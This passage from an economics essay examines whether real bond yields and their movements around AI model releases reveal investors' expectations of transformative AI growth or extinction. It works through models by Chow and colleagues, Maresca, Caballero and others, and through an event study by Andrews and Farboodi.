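| 0.5 | 1.9% (Ramsey rule) | none | 1.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.7% (Ramsey rule) | none | below zero | – |

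When the yield is lower than the assumed rate without AI, no probability fits, and the formula gives a result "below zero". If the rate without AI is held at 1.65%, quadrupling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 only lowers the implied probability from 46% to 39%, because an extra dollar after a long boom is nearly worthless in either case. But if the Ramsey rule also sets the rate without AI, the same change in $\sigma$ lowers the result from 40% to below zero. So uncertainty about $\sigma$ matters mostly because it makes the rate without AI uncertain.

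The New York Fed's estimate of the neutral rate is a poor stand-in for the rate in such a world. Some investors think the true neutral rate is higher because of AI investment and government borrowing. If AI spending has already raised the neutral rate, using it as the starting point leaves out some of the effect being measured. The New York Fed's estimate is also for short-term rates.

Chow and colleagues also tried a cruder method that needs no assumption about $\sigma$. They fitted a straight line to past real yields and the growth that followed, then used it to forecast growth. A ten-year American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and a British yield of −0.2% predicted 0.7%. They warned that this took the regression "far too seriously". For the American yield of 2.78% in November 2026, the same line predicts growth of nearly 4% a year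 until 2036. The United States grew at around 4% at the height of the late-1990s boom, and few people would expect it to average that for ten years. Either investors have become very optimistic about growth or something other than expected growth has raised the yield.

### What else has raised real yields

If AI explained the entire rise in the 30-year real yield since November 2021, the model would imply about a 4% chance per year of transformative AI arriving, or 71% by 2056. Nobody in this debate attributes the whole rise to AI, and the yield was unusually low in November 2021.

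In 2021 the Federal Reserve was buying large amounts of government debt to support the economy, including a large share of the small TIPS market. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, attributes the 30-year real yield of −0.6% at the end of that year to this buying. The yield rose sharply once the Fed wound down its purchases and, from the second half of 2022, began shrinking its holdings. The Fed still owned 17.6% of all TIPS in July 2026. Chow and colleagues, writing a year after the purchases began to slow, attributed the rise during 2022 to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which together raised short-term real rates and the risk premium on long bonds. Halperin has kept to that view. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center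 interview recorded in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he said the rise since the pandemic was probably the result of monetary policy.

The rise during 2026 has come mostly from real yields rather than expected inflation. Mint calculates that real yields account for 0.76 of the 0.83 percentage points that the ten-year Treasury yield gained between 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the end of the summer. This could be a sign of AI under Chow and colleagues' theory, in which the prospect of faster growth or extinction raises real yields, but heavier government borrowing raises them too, and Mint attributes the rise to debt. American companies had also issued nearly $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026 by the end of August, 27% more than a year before, partly to pay for AI. Private investors, who care more about price than central banks do,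 now hold about 75% of Treasuries, up from about 50% a decade ago.

Chavez-Dreyfuss, Banerjee and Robertson (2026), in *US borrowing costs rise as treasury investors demand higher yields*, report that buyers still bid at the August auctions but demanded 5.216% on 30-year bonds, a 25-year high. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights told them that part of the cost of running deficits of 5% to 6% of GDP was a "fiscal and inflation risk premium". Long yields have also risen elsewhere. The Business Times' *Why high yields on government bonds are causing alarm* reports that Britain's 30-year yield is at its highest since 1998 and Japan's is close to a record. The article's explanation is that these countries also have large deficits and stubborn inflation, which are more ordinary causes than a worldwide AI boom, though a boom would also fit the pattern.

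Borrowing by AI companies can also raise interest rates, even if no one expects 30% growth. Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion from Meta and thinks such borrowing is probably pushing rates up already.

Robin Brooks used a sharp fall in AI shares in November 2026 to test whether government borrowing or AI companies' borrowing was holding up long-term yields. If AI companies' debt was responsible, he reasoned, the yield on ten-year borrowing that starts ten years from now should have fallen along with the shares. It did not, Collection Industry News reports, and he took this as evidence that investors were worried about public debt. But the test covers only about a week of trading, and companies probably did not change their borrowing plans in that time. If hopes of AI-driven growth had been propping up yields for the 2040s, bad news about AI should have lowered those yields too,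 unless traders thought the news was only about profits.

The yield curve, the pattern of yields across maturities, gives another clue. If the yearly probability of AI arriving is constant, the prospect of AI raises long yields more than short ones, because a boom has more time to make people rich before a long bond matures. With a rate of 1.65% without AI and a yearly arrival probability of 1.7%, the model gives yields of 2.8% at ten years and 3.2% at thirty, which match those of 23 November after rounding. But an ordinary term premium would produce the same slope, so the match doesn't show that investors expect AI.

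The change since August fits the model much worse. A rise in the arrival probability large enough to explain the 30-year yield's gain of 0.23 points should have lifted the ten-year yield by about 0.17 points, but the ten-year yield gained 0.38. Investors might have raised their estimate for only the next few years, which would lift the ten-year yield more, but a simpler explanation is that traders came to expect a stricter Fed. *US-Anleihen* gives this reason for the jump in the ten-year real yield from 2.66% to 2.91% between 9 and 13 November. For AI alone to explain that jump in the model, the yearly arrival probability would have to rise by about 0.4 points in four trading sessions, as much as the entire probability in the top row of the table.

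### Forecasters and bond prices

Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median date $N$ years away corresponds to a constant yearly probability of $1-0.5^{1/N}$. The table converts several well-known forecasts this way, counting from 2026, and applies the model to them, assuming no term premium and a rate of 1.65% without AI. The forecasts come from Chow and colleagues' working paper, except for the even chance by 2036, which is included for comparison. The actual 30-year yield is 3.19%.

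| Forecast | Median date | Yearly probability | 30-year real rate in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance within ten years | 2036 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Tom Davidson's growth model, 2023 | 2043 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Survey of machine-learning researchers, 2022 | 2059 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Survey of economists by Anton Korinek and co-authors | after 2070 | under 1.6% | under 3.0% |

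On these assumptions, the yield corresponds to a median date of about 2066, between the researchers' and the economists'. In early 2023, by contrast, Chow and colleagues could say that yields were too low for almost any forecast then in circulation. The yield is now about 0.3 percentage points from the level implied by the machine-learning researchers' forecast, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, but still nearly three points from the level implied by Cotra's. Under the less generous assumptions, with a rate of 2.8% without AI, investors would be more sceptical than the median economist.

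These forecasts are three or four years old. Newer ones might be further from bond prices, since forecasters have predicted earlier dates for general AI after some of the major model releases.

The forecasts also concern different events. The surveys asked about machines that match or outperform people, and a person can expect such machines by 2040 without expecting the economy to grow by 30% a year. When the Centre for Macroeconomics surveyed European economists in 2023 about the effect of AI on world growth over the next decade, 64% chose growth of 4% to 6%, and many of them commented that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36% expected no change.

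Suppose every investor gives AI an even chance of arriving within ten years and sees no risk of extinction, but expects it to raise growth to 5% instead of 30%. If the rate without AI would be 1.65%, the model gives a 30-year yield of 3.3%, almost exactly the actual yield. So the yield that implied a median date of 2066 is also consistent with a median date of 2036 if AI raises growth to only 5%. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin called 5% growth astounding but said it would be hard to detect from interest rates, and he claimed only that rates rule out the extreme scenario happening soon.

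That narrower claim seems right if the model is right. A single yield cannot determine the arrival probability, the growth that follows, the term premium and the rate without AI all at once. Reasonable choices for the last three move the implied chance of arrival by 2056 from zero to nearly half. But no reasonable choice in the table brings a real rate of 7.8% down to 3.19%. For the 3.19% rate to be consistent with an even chance of 30% growth or extinction within ten years, the rate without AI would have to be about −3%, below even the yield on the 50-year British bond of 2021.

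All of this assumes that a greater chance of AI raises yields, which Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, disputes. According to an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, AI in his model has a small negative effect on yields at every maturity, even when firms adopt it very quickly. If he is right, a 30-year yield of 3.19% could not rule out even the ten-year forecast.

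## Could transformative AI lower interest rates?

The calculations in the last section treat the whole economy as one household, so a boom makes everyone richer at the same speed. AI might instead make the owners of data centres and AI companies very rich while other people lose their wages. Maresca has modelled that outcome twice, and interest rates rise to 10% or more in his 2025 model but fall to about zero in his 2026 model. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities."

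### Saving to own a share of AI

In Maresca's 2025 model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. He assumes that a household's share of those wages depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and so on) it owns at that moment. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much capital matters. If $\lambda$ is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker. If $\lambda$ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more AI labour is concentrated among the rich.

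Households that expect this start saving at once, because anyone who is poor on the day AI arrives will have no wages and little AI labour either. So much saving might be expected to push interest rates down. But capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour and bonds don't, so each household would rather borrow to buy capital than lend. The interest rate has to rise until lenders get enough to make up for the claim on AI that they are passing up. (All the households in the model are identical and do the same thing, so in the end nobody gets a larger share than anyone else.)

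Maresca used the same growth rates as Chow and colleagues, 1.8% before AI and 30% after it. He took arrival dates from Cotra and from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave a higher probability to arrival in the next few years than Cotra did.

| Arrival dates | How households share AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally ($\lambda=0$) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
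| Cotra | In proportion to wealth ($\lambda=1$) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | Mostly to the rich ($\lambda=4$) | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | Equally ($\lambda=0$) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth ($\lambda=1$) | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | Mostly to the rich ($\lambda=4$) | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The rows with equal shares show the effect of growth alone. The one-year rate hardly moves from its usual 3% because it equals the return on existing capital, which doesn't change immediately. Households that expect a boom spend more than the economy produces for 5 to 12 years by letting its capital run down. Competition for AI labour adds five to seven percentage points to the 30-year rate when each household's share of AI labour is proportional to its wealth.

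The weakest premise is that bonds don't count towards a household's share. If the share depended on total wealth, a million dollars of Treasury bonds would be as useful as a million dollars of capital, and bonds would not need to pay more. The interest rate would then follow the return on capital, which falls in the model as households save. So the direction of the result depends on an assumption that is hard to defend, since the owner could sell a bond the day before AI arrived. The model also has households saving about 80% of output at the start, which Maresca himself calls extreme. He also accepts that he has left out how saving would pay for data centres and might bring AI forward.

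### Workers who can only buy safe assets

In the 2026 model, households are no longer identical. Some own shares, and others live on their wages and can save only in safe assets. When AI threatens to automate most human labour, the wage earners save as much as they can, which drives the safe interest rate down to about zero, while growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets) rises from 6% to over 20%.

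A made-up economy shows how fast growth and a zero interest rate can occur together. Half its households are workers and half are owners, and each household has $100 this year. Next year each owner will have $140 and each worker $80, so total income will grow by 10%. As before, $\rho=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$.

The workers want to save some of this year's income, and the owners want to borrow against next year's. If the owners can borrow freely, each worker lends about $14, everyone's spending grows by 10%, and the interest rate is 11%. The rate would be the same if everyone's income had grown by 10%, so inequality alone does not change it in this case.

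Suppose instead that each owner can borrow at most $9.50. The workers still want to lend more than that, so the rate has to fall to about 0%, where they no longer do. If the limit is $5, the rate is −10%.

The safe rate can therefore be low only if something stops the owners from borrowing all that the workers want to lend. In Maresca's model, an owner who borrowed at zero to buy shares would expect to make more than 20% a year, but owners don't borrow enough to push the safe rate back up. Shares may be too risky to buy with borrowed money, or lenders may refuse to lend for this purpose. Governments can also borrow when the owners can't or won't. If the Treasury sells more bonds, frightened workers have more of them to buy, and the rate doesn't have to fall as far.

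The assumption that workers can't buy shares is the most doubtful one. Anyone with a retirement account can buy a share fund, and an expected return of over 20% would give them good reason to. But many people own no shares, and someone who expects to lose their job next year may sensibly refuse to hold savings that could halve before then. The assumption therefore describes some of the population well, and its effect on interest rates depends on how much of the demand for bonds comes from them.

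### Whose money sets bond prices?

Defenders of the interest-rate argument can reply that markets weight investors by wealth. A person investing $10 million has as much influence on the price of a bond as ten thousand people investing $1,000 each. If the people with most of the money expect AI to make them richer, they have less reason to save, whatever happens to everyone else.

In the example above, workers and owners started with equal incomes. Suppose instead that workers start with a tenth of all income, and that workers again lose a fifth of their income while owners gain 40%. Total income grows by 34%, and with free borrowing the interest rate is 35%. Owners have to borrow only about 2% of their income to absorb everything workers want to lend, compared with 14% before, so a borrowing limit would have to be very tight to affect the interest rate.

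This reply works against a model in which the losers are poor, but it is weaker if the losers include surgeons, lawyers and programmers, who own a lot of shares and bonds and could also lose a lot of future wages. Pension funds also complicate it because they buy bonds with workers' money. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth away from the households "who price safe bonds", so the mechanism fails if those households gain.

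### Owners who save more as they get richer

In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, saving by the wealthy lowers the interest rate. Workers in the model spend all their wages and own no assets.

In the model, AI capital, such as data centres, does tasks that people used to do, and its owners receive the income from those tasks. If AI adds as much labour as people supply, workers' share of national income halves, for example from two thirds to one third. Wages can still rise, because firms also build more of the ordinary capital that people work with, and a third of a much larger income may be more than two thirds of the old one.

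The owners, according to Caballero, like having wealth as well as spending it. In the standard model people with steady spending will hold wealth only if it earns $\rho$, their rate of impatience. Caballero's owners accept less than that, because the wealth itself is worth something to them. If $c$ is their spending and $\theta$ measures how much they like wealth, they accept a return of $R=\rho-\theta c$. When the economy has settled down, they spend exactly the return on their wealth $W$, so $c=RW$, and the two equations give

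$$R=\frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

If $\rho$ is 3% and $\theta W$ is 0.5, the interest rate is 2%. If the owners' wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 1.5%. With $\theta=0$, it would stay at 3% however rich they became.

However, the rate rises before it falls. In Caballero's model, the economy can settle in a state with little capital or one with a great deal, and it moves from the first to the second only if investors overestimate the return on AI capital for a time. Their optimism raises the price of capital, so firms build more of it. Interest rates rise during this boom because nobody will lend at a low rate while they believe capital pays so well. Investors gradually lose their optimism as returns disappoint them. If firms have built enough capital by then, the economy continues to the richer state, and the interest rate ends up lower than it was at the beginning. If the disappointment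 comes too early, the economy returns to the low-capital state.

Caballero interprets the fall in bond yields around AI model releases as news about the richer state that follows the boom. That is possible, but his model predicts higher rates during the boom, so traders would have to be looking past it, and a ten-year bond might mature before the boom ended.

Caballero offers no estimate of the size of these effects, and calls his figures illustrative. More importantly, neither of his two states has any growth. Under the Ramsey rule, rates are high when people are getting richer quickly, whereas his low rate applies after people have become rich and growth has stopped. His account may be right, but a low rate after growth ends is little guide to bond yields in an economy growing by 30% a year. His assumption that the rich keep saving more as their wealth grows has better support. It comes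 from work by the economist Ludwig Straub, who found that richer households spend a smaller share of any extra wealth.

### Growth that makes Treasuries safer

Economists usually treat the US government as certain to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, drop that assumption. They start from the fact that taxes minus non-interest spending must eventually pay for the debt. Growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue and save only $43 billion on mandatory programmes such as Social Security. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, making Treasury bondholders more likely to be repaid in full and in dollars that had kept their value.

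The three economists took the Budget Office's 30-year forecast, raised productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, and recalculated the value of the debt. It rose by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of the $32.1 trillion total. They say nominal Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully allowed for this, though later in the same post they give 1.01 points for the same case. With half a point of extra growth, debt would reach 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

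They accept that growth raises safe interest rates. In their calculation, the real rate rises by about as much as productivity growth does in the long run, and without that rise the gain would have been $2.5 trillion instead of $1.3 trillion. Treasury yields fall anyway because investors demand less compensation for inflation and for the risk of lending to a heavily indebted government. Of the 1.01 points, they attribute 0.39 to lower expected inflation, 0.44 to a smaller term premium, and 0.17 to a higher convenience yield, the interest investors give up because Treasuries are easy to sell and to borrow against. Lower expected inflation should not affect TIPS yields, because TIPS already protect their owners from inflation.

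The argument assumes that Congress would save the extra revenue. Kung, Lustig and Paron say the obvious risk is that it would not, since the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Even without tax cuts, AI may help the budget less than other kinds of growth would. Researchers writing for Brookings estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But they also estimate that five effects specific to AI could offset more than half of that improvement, leaving a deficit of over 4%. These include a shift from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly, and longer lives, which raise pension spending.

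This effect is also limited. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that one extra point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%. But the owner of a Treasury bond is owed only fixed payments. Once investors are sure of receiving them, further budget surpluses go to taxpayers, through lower taxes or higher spending, and the bond can't double in value unless yields fall far below zero or consumer prices collapse. Better public finances could remove the risk premium from Treasury yields, which might lower them by a point or so. That could not cancel the effect of 30% growth, which is many times larger in the simple model. The argument matters most for a modest AI boom, in which growth might raise safe rates by a point or two and better public finances might hide the increase.

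### What if money stays useful in a rich future?

All the models so far assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more dollars. Nicholas Decker, in the passage Marginal Revolution quotes, questions whether that will hold. He distinguishes between producing more of the same goods and producing goods that nobody could buy before. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI mostly made goods better while their prices stayed the same, Decker argues, a dollar would buy more satisfaction in the future than today. People would want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

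Whether they would depends on $\sigma$. If every product becomes twice as good, a dollar buys twice as much as before, but people are also better supplied with everything, which makes any addition worth less to them. When $\sigma=1$ the two effects cancel exactly. Writing $g$ for the growth of spending and $q$ for the growth of quality, the Ramsey rule becomes

$$r\approx\rho+\sigma g+(\sigma-1)q$$

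Better goods lower the interest rate if $\sigma$ is below 1 and raise it if $\sigma$ is above 1. If spending grows by 2% and quality by 28%, the exact version of the formula gives a rate of −10% with $\sigma=0.5$ and more than 30% with $\sigma=2$. Chow and colleagues' estimate from growth forecasts is 0.53, which is consistent with Decker's argument.

It is easier to see how AI could lower interest rates if it creates entirely new products. Suppose a household spends $100 on ten kinds of things, $10 on each. Next year it will have $130 and 13 kinds of things to buy, so it will still spend $10 on each. An extra dollar will then be as useful as it is now, and the interest rate that leaves the household content will be 1%, which reflects only its impatience. With only the original ten kinds, the rate would be 31%. With 15 kinds, the household would spend less on each than it does now, and the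 rate would be about −12%. A treatment that added decades of healthy life might have this effect by itself, if people expected to need a lot of money for it.

Growth has always brought new products, yet real rates have been higher when people expected faster growth, at least in the data that Chow and colleagues trust. The 0.53 estimate therefore already includes any effect that products such as televisions and antibiotics had on saving. Decker's objection changes the prediction only if new products make up a larger share of growth from AI than they did of past growth. That could be true if AI speeds up research, but nobody can measure it in advance.

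Better goods can hold down TIPS yields only to the extent that official statistics miss the improvement. When statisticians count an improvement in quality as a fall in price, the consumer price index and the payments on TIPS go down, and buyers would want a higher real yield to compensate. Statisticians probably miss a good deal of improvement, especially in products with no earlier version for comparison.

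### Borrowing to build

In models where transformative AI lowers interest rates, it mostly does so by making people save more. Rates also depend on how much businesses want to borrow, and AI almost certainly pushes rates up, at least for a while, by increasing that demand.

Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output, the owners of capital receive a third of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out every year. Capital then earns about 11% a year, or 6% after depreciation. If AI doubles the effective supply of labour overnight, output goes up by nearly 60%, because there are more workers, human or artificial, for every machine. The return on capital after depreciation rises to 12.6%. Firms will want to borrow and build at any interest rate below that, and competition for funds drives the rate up towards it. Once they have doubled the country's capital as well, the return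 is back to 6%.

Cowen makes this argument in words, comparing the arrival of general AI to billions of potential workers joining the world economy at roughly the same time. He thinks investment could rise by 5% or more of American GDP over a fairly short period, and that saving would not keep up, partly because ageing societies are spending their accumulated wealth. Spending on AI is already approaching that scale. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year, and describes a growing consensus that the move from saving to investment will raise the neutral rate.

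The effect may be smaller than the totals suggest. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, notes that large firms account for most AI adoption. If a handful of them keep the profits, the investment boom may be narrower than it looks, and displaced workers may cut their spending by more than other workers increase theirs. Rabobank's analysts, in FXStreet's *Fed* (2026), think the shortage will be of electricity and copper rather than capital. If they are right, companies that can't spend more on data centres would not compete with other borrowers for that money, though rising copper and power prices could still worry bond investors.

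Stracke, of PIMCO, blames AI companies' demand for capital for much of this year's rise in yields, while a PIMCO analysis argues that AI could lower neutral rates over the medium term through precautionary saving and better public finances. These views are compatible if the borrowing comes early and the extra saving later, as in Caballero's model. But the yield on a 30-year bond averages both periods.

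### How much could these effects hide?

On the assumptions of the last section, an even chance of transformative AI within ten years should put the 30-year real rate at 7.8%, but the actual rate is 3.19%. Better public finances are unlikely to explain a gap of more than four points. Restricted borrowing could explain it if frightened workers hold enough of the market, and so could a flood of new products. We can conclude from bond yields that investors reject an imminent boom only if neither effect is strong. I think it is more likely than not that the effect of restricted borrowing isn't strong, because wealthy investors have much more money than the workers in Maresca's model. I am much less sure about new products.

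Extinction is different because people in these models have no reason to save for a future in which they expect to be dead. Low yields are therefore better evidence against widespread fear of extinction than against widespread hope of a boom.

| Model or argument | What drives the result | Effect on interest rates | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Everyone expects to be much richer, or dead | Up | 30-year rate from 2.8% to 5.9% on Cotra's dates |
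| Maresca, 2025 | Households compete to own AI labour | Up | 30-year rate of about 12% if wealth decides the shares |
| Maresca, 2026 | Workers fear for their wages and can buy only safe assets | Down | Safe rate near zero; small fall in long yields |
| Caballero | Rich owners save more as their wealth grows | Up during the boom, down afterwards | No estimate |
| Kung, Lustig and Paron | Growth improves public finances | Safe rate up, Treasury yields down | Nominal yields 0.7 points lower for 0.1 points of extra growth |
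| Decker | New and better goods keep extra dollars useful | Down, or up by less than growth implies | No estimate |
| Cowen | Firms borrow to build | Up | No estimate |

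## What happens to bond yields when AI models are released?

Changes in bond yields over a few weeks are easier to interpret than the level of yields, because slow influences such as an ageing population barely change in that time. Andrews and Farboodi therefore studied yields in the weeks around major AI model releases, when investors probably learned something about how fast AI was advancing. They averaged over many releases so that unrelated news would tend to cancel out. This method, called an event study, does not require an estimate of what interest rates would be without AI, which was the largest source of uncertainty in the earlier calculations.

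### Thirty releases in three years

The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, covers model releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four laboratories that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two models. There are 31 models but 30 release dates, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day in March 2023. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025.

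For each release, Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before it to 30 trading days after it. They also tried a window of 15 days on either side. They started before the release because some people see a model before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Yields moved as usual until 10 to 15 trading days before a release, then fell, and were still lower six weeks after it. They fell by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, which would add about 1.7% to the price of a bond with a duration of 17. Bond yields often move that much for other reasons, and ten-year real yields jumped by more than twice as much in November 2026.

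Windows this long overlap, especially in 2025. To avoid crediting one release with the effect of another, Andrews and Farboodi ran a regression on daily changes in yields:

$$\Delta y_t=\sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-30}^{30}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in a yield on day $t$, the dates $\tau$ are the releases, and $\alpha_j$ is the typical change $j$ trading days after a release (or before it, if $j$ is negative). The term in braces includes $\alpha_j$ only when day $t$ is $j$ trading days from a release, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything else. On 8 August 2025, for example, GPT-5 was one trading day old, Claude Opus 4.1 was three and xAI's Grok 4 was 22, so the regression models that day's change as $\alpha_1+\alpha_3+\alpha_{22}$ plus noise. The sum of all the $\alpha_j$ is the total effect of a release. The method assumes that every release has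 the same effect and that the effects of different releases add together. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but ignoring the overlap between releases would be worse.

### Could the falls be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi tested this in two main ways. One was a permutation test, in which they picked random dates, with the same number in each year as the actual releases, and ran the regression on those dates instead. They repeated this 5,000 times to find how far yields usually seem to move around arbitrary dates. The test is valid if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random.

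Release dates may not be random, since a laboratory might hurry out a model to answer a rival's. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in each direction. It assumes instead that yield changes behave in the same way statistically throughout the period. The test also needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

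Andrews and Farboodi ran these tests on seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of TIPS. If the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The actual risk is smaller because yields at neighbouring maturities move together. To correct for it, Andrews and Farboodi compared the most extreme result across all the maturities with the most extreme results from the random or shifted dates. This gives one p-value for each test and window, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if releases had no effect.

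| Releases | Window (trading days either side) | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI nearer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought forecasts of general AI nearer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts further away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts further away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

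For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the 5% level, and neither 30-day result is significant even at 10%. Longer windows include more unrelated news, which could easily hide a real effect. Choosing the 15-day window after seeing that it worked better would be a mistake, but the 2025 versions of the paper already used 15 days. Doubling each test's smaller p-value to account for the two windows gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, which is only suggestive evidence of an effect.

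### Releases that brought general AI nearer

A release can be good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. To tell which, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about the date of the first general AI system, defined as a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

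The fall in yields is almost entirely in the first group. The p-value for those 17 releases is 0.007 (0.014 after doubling), the strongest result in the table. But a clear result for one group and none for the other does not prove that the groups differ, since the smaller group is also noisier. A better test is whether yields fell more when forecasts moved more. They did over the 15-day window, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The corrected p-value was 0.003 over 15 days but 0.441 over 30 days.

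The result does not depend on one or two dates. The March 2023 releases, for example, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which sent investors into Treasury bonds. Yields still fell around the "nearer" releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, although some of the results were no longer significant. The falls at long maturities also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew their random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

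Including 2025 may be a bigger problem. The earlier versions ended in 2024 partly to avoid the 2025 tariff announcements, which moved bond yields and could also have changed people's expectations about AI. Forecasts and yields cover the same weeks, so any news that affected both would look like an effect of AI models. The estimates point the same way in all three periods (to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), so tariffs probably don't explain everything.

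It is also odd that yields fell after good news about AI progress but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 releases that pushed back the expected arrival of general AI, and by 1.3 points around the other 17. Both groups may therefore have contained good news. But the probability was above 95% from the autumn of 2023 onwards and had little room to rise, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the seven releases in 2022 and 2023. The explanation is reasonable, but there is no way to check it for the other 23 releases.

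### Did investors only change their minds about extinction?

A yield can fall because people expect to be poorer. It can also fall because they think extinction or complete abundance has become less likely, since those are the two outcomes in which $M$ would be zero. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to test whether the chance of these extreme outcomes was the only thing that changed.

Their test compares two bonds that pay on the same date, an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS. Neither would be worth anything in the extreme outcomes, so a change in the chance of those outcomes moves both prices by the same proportion and leaves their ratio alone:

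$$\frac{P_{\text{Treasury}}}{P_{\text{TIPS}}}=\left(\frac{1+y_{\text{Treasury}}}{1+y_{\text{TIPS}}}\right)^{-h}$$

Here $h$ is the number of years to the payment. Suppose both bonds pay in 20 years and yield 4.5% and 2%. Their prices are 41.5 and 67.3 cents per dollar, a ratio of 0.616. If the chance of extinction before the payment falls from 10% to 5%, both prices rise by 5.6%, to 43.8 and 71.0 cents. Both yields fall by about 0.28 points, and the ratio is still 0.616.

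The ratio rose in the data. It hardly moved for short bonds, but the rise was marginally significant at nine years and became more significant at longer maturities. Andrews and Farboodi therefore reject the idea that investors only lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction or abundance. Investors may have done that, but something else must also have changed. The most natural explanation is that they came to expect less inflation in the long run, since ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS.

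That conclusion relies on the 30-day window, which gave the weaker results. It also assumes that the two bonds differ only in their protection against inflation. Ordinary Treasuries are easier to sell quickly than TIPS, and nervous investors pay extra for that. If investors became nervous around some releases for unrelated reasons, the ratio would rise even if the only belief about AI they had changed was how likely extinction or abundance is.

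### How much would beliefs have to change?

To turn yields into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates, the rates on loans that begin at a future date. A forward rate can be worked out from the yields on two bonds. Theirs begin ten years from now, because they found that the simple model fits only from about that point, and end in year $h$, which runs from 11 to 20. Leaving out terms unrelated to AI, the rate is approximately

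$$f_h\approx\rho+p+\sigma\mu-\tfrac12\sigma^2(h-10)\,v$$

where $p$ is the yearly probability that extinction or abundance arrives, $\mu$ is the growth that investors expect from AI, and $v$ is the variance of their estimate of that growth. A change in $p$ or $\mu$ moves the forward rates for every $h$ by the same amount. A change in $v$ tilts them, because an error about the growth rate compounds over time.

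Around the average release, the forward rates fell by 0.098 percentage points with almost no tilt, so more uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to explain the fall. If the whole fall came from $p$, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points per release. If it all came from growth and $\sigma$ is 2, they lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points.

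Over 30 releases, these numbers add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly probability. An investor who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025, even though technology companies were greatly increasing their spending on AI in those years. The fall in probability is even harder to believe. Since a probability can't be negative, investors would have to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or 59% over 30 years. In the simple model, a chance that high adds nearly three points to real interest rates. The 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without this risk it would have been about −1.3%.

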